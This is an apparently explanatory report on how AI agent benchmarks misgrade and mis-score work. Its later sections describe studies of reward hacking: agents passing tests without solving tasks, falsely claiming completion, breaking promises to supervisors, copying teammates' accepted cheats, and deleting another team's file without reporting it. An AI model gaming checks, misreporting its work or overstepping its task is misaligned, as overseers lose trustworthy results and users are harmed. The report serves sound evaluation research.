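On some tasks, the input values didn't affect the correct output. For example, the function relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 from its input and replaces any negative result with zero. If every random input is below 2, the correct output is always zero, and a kernel that ignores its input and returns zero will pass.

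To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues sampled three generated kernels for each task in the benchmark's first level. They had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write a test for each, then checked the tests by hand and ran them on a large set of kernels from another team's system. KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points.

That figure covers one system's kernels on the 2025 version of the benchmark, and other systems may make different mistakes. It also depends on what "correct" means. A kernel that works for only one input shape is a poor replacement for a general library function, but it might be good enough for an engineer whose data always has that shape.

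### Comparing final states

A state grader such as τ-bench's compares the whole final database with a reference, which avoids most of the problems with matching text. But it can't distinguish an agent that left the database unchanged for a good reason from one that did nothing.

This is how the do-nothing agent passed 38% of the original airline tasks and beat the GPT-4o agent. It also beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which scored 35%, according to slides by Zhu in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Repeating the test doesn't expose the do-nothing agent, because it passes the same tasks every time.

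Zhu and colleagues call this a 38% overestimate, which is right for the idle agent, but a working agent's score was not necessarily 38 points too high. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and explains this to the customer deserves to pass. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, so it must have changed the database in some of the tasks where it should have left it alone, and those were real failures.

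State graders also wrongly fail work when a task has more than one acceptable result. One question in the database benchmark BIRD asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, one reasonable query returns both and another returns only one. The grader has a single reference result, so it marks one of these queries wrong.

In τ-bench, the reference was sometimes wrong. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and shop tasks that told the customer to pay with "the credit card" when there were several on file. Its researchers released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. The Princeton leaderboard's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* instead keeps only the 26 airline tasks without known faults. Sierra's 2026 release also includes fixes from outside audits.

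An agent that does nothing can pass a task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database, even if the answer key is right. To prevent this, the grader would also have to check that the agent looked up the booking or gave the customer the right reason for refusing.

WebArena and OSWorld check only the parts of the environment that matter for the task, so an agent that did what the user asked but also damaged something else could still pass.

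On some tasks, WebArena Verified also checks for particular network requests from the browser, which can fail an agent that does the task another way. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) introduces Baya, an agent that works through websites' programming interfaces. Baya could create the forum post a task asked for without sending the browser request the grader required. Its developers went back to checking outcomes on such tasks.

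### Asking a language model

A judging model receives the task, either the agent's answer or the full transcript, and often a reference answer, then returns a verdict or a score. It can accept a correct paraphrase that a text match would reject, but it can also accept a plausible wrong answer.

In one WebArena task, an agent must work out how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the judge marked it correct. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A". A judge can make such simple mistakes and still be accurate on average. Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a judge without validating it, though their own item-by-item assessment credits WebArena's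 builders with measuring the judge's accuracy.

The software company ServiceNow, which maintains WebArena Verified, has since replaced the benchmark's LLM judge with exact checks. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* says the change was meant to make results more stable and reproducible. The instructions now tell the agent what form its answer should take. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, also relies mainly on fixed checks, which agreed with a judging model 99.87% of the time. Its tasks leave little room for interpretation, though it still uses the judge for two subjective goals.

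The Surfer 2 paper replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. A vote reduces random errors, but five copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes. The developers also graded their own agent with this changed grader, so its score isn't directly comparable with older ones.

A judge's accuracy depends on what it has to detect and what information it gets. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to find rule violations in τ-bench transcripts, giving it the policy, the correct outcome and the whole conversation. They checked 150 of its findings by hand and confirmed 89.3%.

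Judges do much worse at noticing when an agent falsely claims to have finished. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which confident wording misled the judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These two results use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. The 89.3% is the share of reported violations that were real, and it doesn't account for violations the judge missed. To measure both false reports and missed violations, someone has to label runs by hand, including the ones the judge passed. Browserbase's *Building verifiers for computer use agents* describes a public set of 246 hand-labeled runs of agents that operate computers.

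### Human review

Human reviewers can consider evidence that a fixed grading rule didn't anticipate, but their results depend on which cases they examine. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers examined every failed run on the benchmark. They changed a failure to a success only if the agent had demonstrably met the requirements and the grader had rejected the run because of a documented limitation, such as an overly strict match. They did not accept an agent's own statement that it had finished as sufficient evidence.

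The reviewers kept both the original and the corrected score, so readers can see how much the grader mattered. But they corrected only failures, so the score could only go up, and it still includes any false passes.

Careful reviewers also disagree, as OpenAI's two reviews did over how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken.

### Right results reached the wrong way

Even a perfect check of the final state can pass work that an employer would reject. An airline agent might cancel the right booking but quote the wrong refund. Cao and colleagues call this *corrupt success* and measured how often it happened on τ-bench with three models as agents. Each model attempted every task four times.

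The GPT-5 judge then applied six tests to each attempt. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, do what it said it had done, and report data accurately. It also had to respect the customer's stated wishes and answer their questions. If the agent failed any of these tests, the attempt no longer counted as a success.

| Agent's model | Shop: reported success | Shop: success without violations | Airline: reported success | Airline: success without violations |
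|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In the shop domain, Mistral's model had a higher reported success rate than Kimi, but a lower one once violations were counted. No model completed more than 24% of the tasks in any domain on all four attempts without a violation.

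The word "corrupt" makes some of these cases sound worse than they were. In the airline domain, forbidden actions made up only 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements, such as references to a policy that didn't exist or miscalculated refunds. The tests also give every violation the same weight, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Still, a customer who is told the wrong refund amount has a legitimate complaint even if the database is correct.

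The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model, so false alarms explain little of the result. They didn't do the same check on the successes that the judge had cleared, so the true rate could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own work and came out best, and the human check doesn't rule out that it was more lenient with itself.

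The benchmark is also partly at fault. A few of the original airline answer keys required a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. In other cases the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which left the agent no chance to carry it out, and the agent sometimes passed by accident. But faulty airline keys can't explain the whole effect, because rates of corrupt success were about as high on the shop tasks.

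### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from Cognition, grades the quality of the finished code as well as whether it works. The standard is whether a project's *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to accept, would merge the agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that maintainers write for each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

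The rubric combines several kinds of grader. Ordinary tests check that the code works. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. A scope check looks for changes to unrelated files, and a judging model reviews style and design. Another model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, which addresses the kind of false fail that narrow tests caused in SWE-bench Verified.

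The criterion requires more than working code. In one task, agents had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaved exactly as it should, but the change failed a blocker because the maintainer was concerned that a later change to the function would split the message in two. That concern is sensible, though another maintainer might have merged the code and fixed it later.

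Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) kept this method and added 43% more blockers. Many of them test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. At its launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks also need larger code changes, so stricter grading may not be the main reason for the lower scores.

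This kind of grading takes a lot of time. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. Part of that time went into testing the rubric. Authors tried to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and to write a valid solution that the rubric would reject. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check whether their scores would differ.

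Lu and colleagues concede that grading by rubric is subjective, and they give no figure for how often two maintainers of the same project would agree. The standard may also be stricter than real practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviews found faults in the merged versions.

Outsiders can't easily check the verdicts because Cognition, which also sells a coding agent called Devin, keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. The main evidence that the verdicts are accurate is also unclear. Lu and colleagues say in one place that FrontierCode has 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer misclassifications of both kinds than other leading benchmarks.

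FrontierCode also grades only the change the agent submits, so it wouldn't catch an agent that produced good code but lied about how it had tested it. Sediqin and colleagues look for such problems in records that benchmarks already save. They rerun the benchmark's own grader on the saved output, trace whether the agent really computed its answer, and compare its final claims with the result. They also repeat each task five times to see whether the result is stable.

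On 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes met them. The other passes weren't all wrong, because a pass also counted against the benchmark if the grader couldn't be rerun, and the main problem on Terminal-Bench was that results changed between attempts. Most of the rejections came from fixed rules that needed no judging model, so these checks cost far less than a week of a maintainer's time, though someone still has to pay for the five runs.

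## How scoring rules turn the same behaviour into different numbers

Even if its tasks are sound and its grader never makes a mistake, a benchmark needs rules for turning the record of attempts into a score. Somebody has to decide what a half-finished task is worth, how many attempts the agent gets, how much it may spend, and how to combine tasks that have little in common. Each choice can move a headline score by tens of points, and some change which agent comes first.

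### Partial credit

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 tasks with ten requirements each. Agent A meets nine of the ten requirements on every task. Agent B meets all ten on 60 tasks and none on the other 40. If a task counts only when the agent meets all ten requirements, A scores zero and B scores 60%. If each requirement earns a tenth of a point, A scores 90% and B still scores 60%.

Which rule is better depends on whether the user can make use of unfinished work. τ-bench gives no partial credit, which suits customer service, because an exchange that sends the customer the wrong office chair has failed even if every other step was right. Someone who uses an agent to draft reports can finish a draft that is nine tenths complete, so they would rather have A. But partial credit can also reward very little work, since an agent can meet a requirement such as "leave the other files alone" by doing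 nothing. FrontierCode's blockers are a compromise, because only changes that meet all of them can earn partial credit.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes steady progress look sudden. If an agent meets each of a task's ten requirements independently 90% of the time, it finishes 35% of tasks. At 98% per requirement, it finishes 82%.

### Any of k tries, or all of k

Suppose an agent has probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then over k attempts:

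chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that all of them succeed (pass^k) = p^k

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 99.97% and the chance of succeeding on all five tries is 32.8%. A developer could truthfully report either figure, or the single-try 80%, for the same agent.

Benchmarks average over many tasks, and two agents can reach the same average in very different ways.

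| Agent | One try | Any of five | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |

A company could use the first agent safely by keeping it away from the 20 tasks it can't do. The second agent might fail on any task, but it becomes very useful if the company can check which attempt succeeded, as proof-checking software allows in mathematics. Without such a check, the company has five answers and no way to choose between them.

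Repeated tries also magnify grading errors. The grader in the earlier example wrongly passes 20% of failed work and wrongly fails 5% of completed work. If it errs independently on each attempt, an agent that completes nothing has a 67% chance of at least one pass in five tries, and a flawless agent has only a 77% chance of passing all five.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the stricter measure to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 questions in families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, those five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On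 the corresponding any-of-four measure, all five scored 100%.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how often good models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a company that works only with text might see fewer failures.

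Small error rates matter more in long jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% accuracy per step, if errors are independent and can't be corrected, the success rate falls below half at the 23rd step. Real agents sometimes notice and repair mistakes, but this benchmark can't measure that because each question takes a single reply.

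In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide agent reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad its failures are). The researchers summarise their results for the US standards agency in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, using twelve measures and five runs per task.

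Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The agents often handled real faults, such as a tool timing out, yet could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old, though newer ones still have trouble with consistency, as the drop on Humanity's First Exam shows.

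### Budgets and scaffolds

A limit on time or money changes both what an agent does and how its work is scored, but leaderboard readers see only the score. Suppose one agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while another costs $5 and succeeds 80% of the time. With one attempt each, the more expensive agent scores higher. If each can spend $5 per task, the cheaper agent gets five attempts and succeeds 99% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent and a reliable check picks out any success.

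Without such a check, the choice depends on the cost of a failure. The cheap agent costs $1.67 per completed task and the expensive one $6.25, but the cheap one fails twice as often. If each failure does more than $20 of damage, the expensive agent is the better buy. A buyer can't work this out from a success rate alone.

Time limits favour fast agents. An agent that needs 40 minutes for a task scores zero under a 30-minute limit and full marks under a one-hour limit. The result can also depend on the speed of the computer, as it could in SWE-Lancer. A limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) avoids that problem, but models divide text differently, so the same limit may allow them different amounts of work. A limit in dollars is closest to what a buyer cares about, but it goes out of date when prices change.

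Developers can also spend heavily on a test. Estimates put OpenAI's computing bill for a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such a score is useful evidence of what a model can do at its best, which matters when assessing danger, but few customers would pay that much for the same work.

The choice of scaffold, which strongly affected GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, raises a similar problem. Giving every model the same scaffold removes one difference between them, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. Letting each developer use its own comes closer to comparing finished products, but then nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model rather than the scaffold. Kelly and colleagues avoided the issue by using questions that need no scaffold, so they learned nothing about how agents perform.

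### Averaging unlike tasks

A plain average of success rates gives every task the same weight, so a two-minute correction counts as much as a day's work. Grouping tasks first changes the weights, as it did for GPT-4o's average on τ-bench. Instead of a plain average, METR reports a time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability. In benchmarks that combine quite different abilities, a ten-point lead in one test may mean much less than the same lead in another.

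Some leaderboards average each model's rank instead of its score. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt compares such benchmarks to elections. Voting theorists have long known that there is no perfect way to combine rankings. Hardt concludes that a benchmark with more varied tasks is more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and that adding weak models can change the order of the top models.

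When models are ordered by their average rank across tests, adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose A beats B on three of five tests and B beats A on the other two. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model C, which comes last on the three tests that A won but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B leads, even though neither A nor B did anything differently. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this, but would give more influence to the tests with the widest spread of scores.

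### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training models to do well on such tests encourages them to invent facts. A guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing an invented fact.

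Their remedy is to choose a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score for answering of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, or p − t. Answering therefore beats staying silent exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula) and 9 points for t = 0.9. The usual rule, with no penalty, is the case t = 0.

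Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the other 40, and the second guesses and gets four right. The usual rule gives them 60 and 64 points. With t = 0.5, the guesser loses one point for each of its 36 mistakes and ends with 28. With t = 0.9, it loses nine points for each mistake and ends with −260.

Some human exams work this way. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE, as well as earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. Researchers had also already used penalties in specialised tests of hallucination. The new proposal was to state the threshold in the instructions and apply the rule to the main benchmarks developers already compete on, because a separate honesty test has little influence if all the other benchmarks reward guessing.

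One objection is that any choice of t is arbitrary. A wrong birthday in casual conversation does much less harm than a wrong drug dose, and no benchmark can set a penalty that suits every use. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that an explicit threshold is still fair, because a model whose confidence matches its accuracy can adapt to any value. They also concede that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out other ways to express doubt, such as asking a question.

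The last point matters more for agents. A coding agent that has repaired most of a program but doubts one function should hand over the work and flag that function rather than discard everything and say "I don't know", but the three-way rule cannot reward it for doing so.

A penalty also makes grading errors more damaging. If the grader wrongly fails a correct answer at t = 0.9, the score goes from +1 to −9, a loss of ten points instead of the one lost without a penalty. On SWE-bench, an agent could be right about the bug and still lose those points because it didn't guess the name of a function. The Princeton University comment reports a related problem in τ-bench, where faulty answer keys made agents look overconfident. Almost all of them scored better on predictability once the researchers kept only verified tasks, but most still couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete from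 those they would fail. Such agents would score badly under the new rule, which is arguably a reason to adopt it.

Kalai and colleagues support the remedy with theory and the survey of benchmarks, but they didn't train a model under the new rule to see whether it made up fewer answers. Leading coding benchmarks have also kept the old rule. SWE-Bench Pro, released in the same month as the proposal, and its repaired 2026 version both grade each patch as a pass or a fail, so an agent that admits it can't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a bad fix.

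### How precise the number is

A score of 60% on 100 tasks can measure performance on those 100 tasks or estimate it for the much larger class of tasks they came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The two need different margins of error, but few of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported any.

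Let n be the number of tasks and k the number of attempts at each. Let B be the variance of the agent's success probability between tasks, and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. If the tasks are a random sample, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W/(nk)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nk)

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance on each of another 50, for an average of 60%. The variance between tasks, B, is 0.09, and the average variance within a task, W, is 0.15. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 4.9 for generalized accuracy. Five attempts per task reduce these to 1.7 and 3.5. Repeating the same 100 tasks can't bring the standard error for generalized accuracy below 3.0, because repetition gives no information about tasks outside the set.

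Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, which are common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the chance of success depends on the system's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a single distribution. Fitting all the systems together uses every system's results to estimate how hard the questions are. The researchers tried the method on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

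According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the method gave generalized accuracies similar to those from ordinary averaging, but with narrower margins of error. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore beat another on GPQA-Diamond without this being good evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

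The method also separates inconsistency from uneven ability. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, they were more consistent on any given question, but their scores varied more between questions. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report this breakdown for agents too, since it shows whether agents fail the same tasks every time.

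The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, only some of which the data can test. Tasks in agent benchmarks may also not be independent. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and an agent that misunderstands one project may fail many of its tasks, so the real uncertainty can be much larger than it would be with the same number of independent tasks. Kelly and colleagues dealt with this in Humanity's First Exam by resampling whole families of questions when they calculated margins of error. No such calculation accounts for how a benchmark's tasks differ from the job a buyer has in mind.

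### Rankings and absolute scores

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that Quanta Magazine repeats in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) when introducing Hardt's new book on them. Researchers reused public test sets for years, against the advice of statisticians, and the field still advanced. Hardt argues that this happened because rankings often carry over to new data even when absolute scores don't. Image-recognition systems ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, as on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Researchers later built a deliberately different collection called ImageNot, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and found the same order.

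Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, describes similar evidence from 2019, when Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the systems hardly changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can rank systems well even if its scores are a poor measure of their absolute performance.

Under the misgrading formula, with the same 5% and 20% error rates as before, systems with true success rates of 30%, 40% and 50% score 42.5%, 50% and 57.5%. Every score is too high, but the ranking is correct, so a buyer who has already decided to purchase one of the three can pick the best. However, a rule that admits any system scoring at least 50% would admit the system whose true success rate is only 40%, despite the correct ranking.

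Koyejo notes that regulators are in a harder position than buyers. A company that distrusts a score can run a pilot before committing, but a regulator often needs public evidence before a system is in use, and developers will optimise for whatever threshold the regulator writes into the rule. A buyer also needs an absolute figure to decide whether any of the systems is good enough to buy.

A flawed grader ranks systems correctly only if it treats them all alike. In the earlier example, the agent whose unfinished work looked finished scored higher than the better agent because the grader passed 40% of its failures and only 20% of the better agent's. Passing anything above about 26% of the worse agent's failures would have reversed the ranking.

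Agent benchmarks have a less reassuring record than ImageNet. Yu and colleagues' corrections to SWE-bench Verified reordered part of its leaderboard. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agent rankings also vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties, the running time and the judge. An agent may lead only because the sample contains many tasks of a kind it does well.

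Hardt extends the ImageNet result to today's language models only with conditions. ImageNet-era systems trained on the same data, but language models train on huge and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so one model may have trained much more than another for a particular kind of test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. That corrects for unequal preparation, but a customer who can only send requests to a finished product may not be able to train the models.

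## What happens when agents learn the grader

Developers also use graders to train agents. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For coding agents, the grader is usually a set of software tests much like a benchmark's. A gap in these tests produces wrong scores, as it would in a benchmark, and also teaches the model to exploit the gap more often. The trained model is then tested on benchmarks whose graders may have the same kind of gap.

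### One cycle of training

In each round of training, the agent attempts many tasks, and some attempts pass the tests. The software reinforces whatever the agent did in the passing attempts, whether or not it solved the problem. The adjusted agent then starts the next round with the same tests.

In a hypothetical example, 99% of the first attempts are honest, and 40% of these complete the task and pass. The other 1% use a shortcut that completes nothing but passes 90% of the time. If the tests stay the same and each approach's share of the next round equals its share of the passes, the odds of a shortcut grow by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, per round. After five rounds, shortcuts make up 37% of attempts. The measured success rate rises from 40.5% to 58%, while the true rate falls from 39.6% to 25%. The false-pass rate, *a* in the misgrading formula, rises from 1.5% to 44%.

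Real training is less bleak, because honest attempts also improve and developers look for shortcuts and penalise them. But even an occasional shortcut will spread if it earns more reward than honest attempts and nobody catches it.

False fails affect training too. Many SWE-Gym tasks reject valid fixes, so an agent in training can solve the problem and get no reward. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

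### Wrong fixes in the training data

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often such tests accept wrong code. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the issue, the tests and part of the developers' fix, and asked for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then ran every passing patch alongside the real fix to see whether they behaved differently. The figures here come from the audit's November revision.

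On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. The June version had reported 28.6%, but on three of the tasks it counted, the only "wrong" patches that passed were the real fix. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. It succeeded on 32.0% without the excerpt from the real fix, which an agent in training wouldn't have. The percentage therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests. These rates also include some harmless differences. Counting only differences in cases that the issue describes, the rates with the excerpt are 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one.

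Rajan also examined training data from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. The released data consists of 5,016 recorded runs used to train an open coding agent, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan executed 873 of the patches that weren't identical to the reference fix, and 19.4% gave a different result from that fix in a case the issue described. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences harmless. One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from a login service.

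A second reviewing model was stricter, and counting every patch that either model rejected raises the rate to 10.5%. The first model rejected 5.4% in another training set, R2E-Gym, and a similar check of a newer set from Nvidia found 2.3%. No person labelled any of these cases.

These figures show that tests rewarded wrong fixes, but not that a model learned bad habits from them. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training, and cites an experiment with short programs in which leaky tests changed scores by only 0.20 points on problems held back from training. But an average score might not reveal a change in how a model behaves when it finds a gap in the tests.

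### Does training make models follow the grader?

A model that tries to do what its developer wants and one that tries to score well with the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

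They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

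A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader over other authorities grew during the run, while its preferences among the other authorities changed little. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

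Before it read any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. Learning from them that the grader rewards honesty made it honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. Good behaviour in a test can therefore depend on the grader as much as bad behaviour does.

The result doesn't describe the released o3 or any other finished product, because safety training might change it. The tests also covered only coding, and the researchers can't rule out that one set of documents was simply more persuasive than the other.

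### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The tracker's score for this test is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

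| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. That would harm a user, but it might not earn a false pass on a benchmark. The 62.8% therefore can't be used as Gemini 3.8 Flash's false-pass rate, but given such a wide range across models, it seems unlikely that one false-pass rate fits them all.

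The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a narrower range in its cybersecurity tests, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it checked attempted to cheat in some runs. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal. AISI's figures are lower bounds, because the model that screened the transcripts may have missed some cases.

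### Impossible tasks and shared records

If no honest agent can pass a task, the task can produce false fails. It can also produce false passes, because cheating is then the only way to score.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited gaming the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

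Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

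Information about the grader was enough to cause cheating, even without a teammate's example. When single agents read one extra sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group with an empty team record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.

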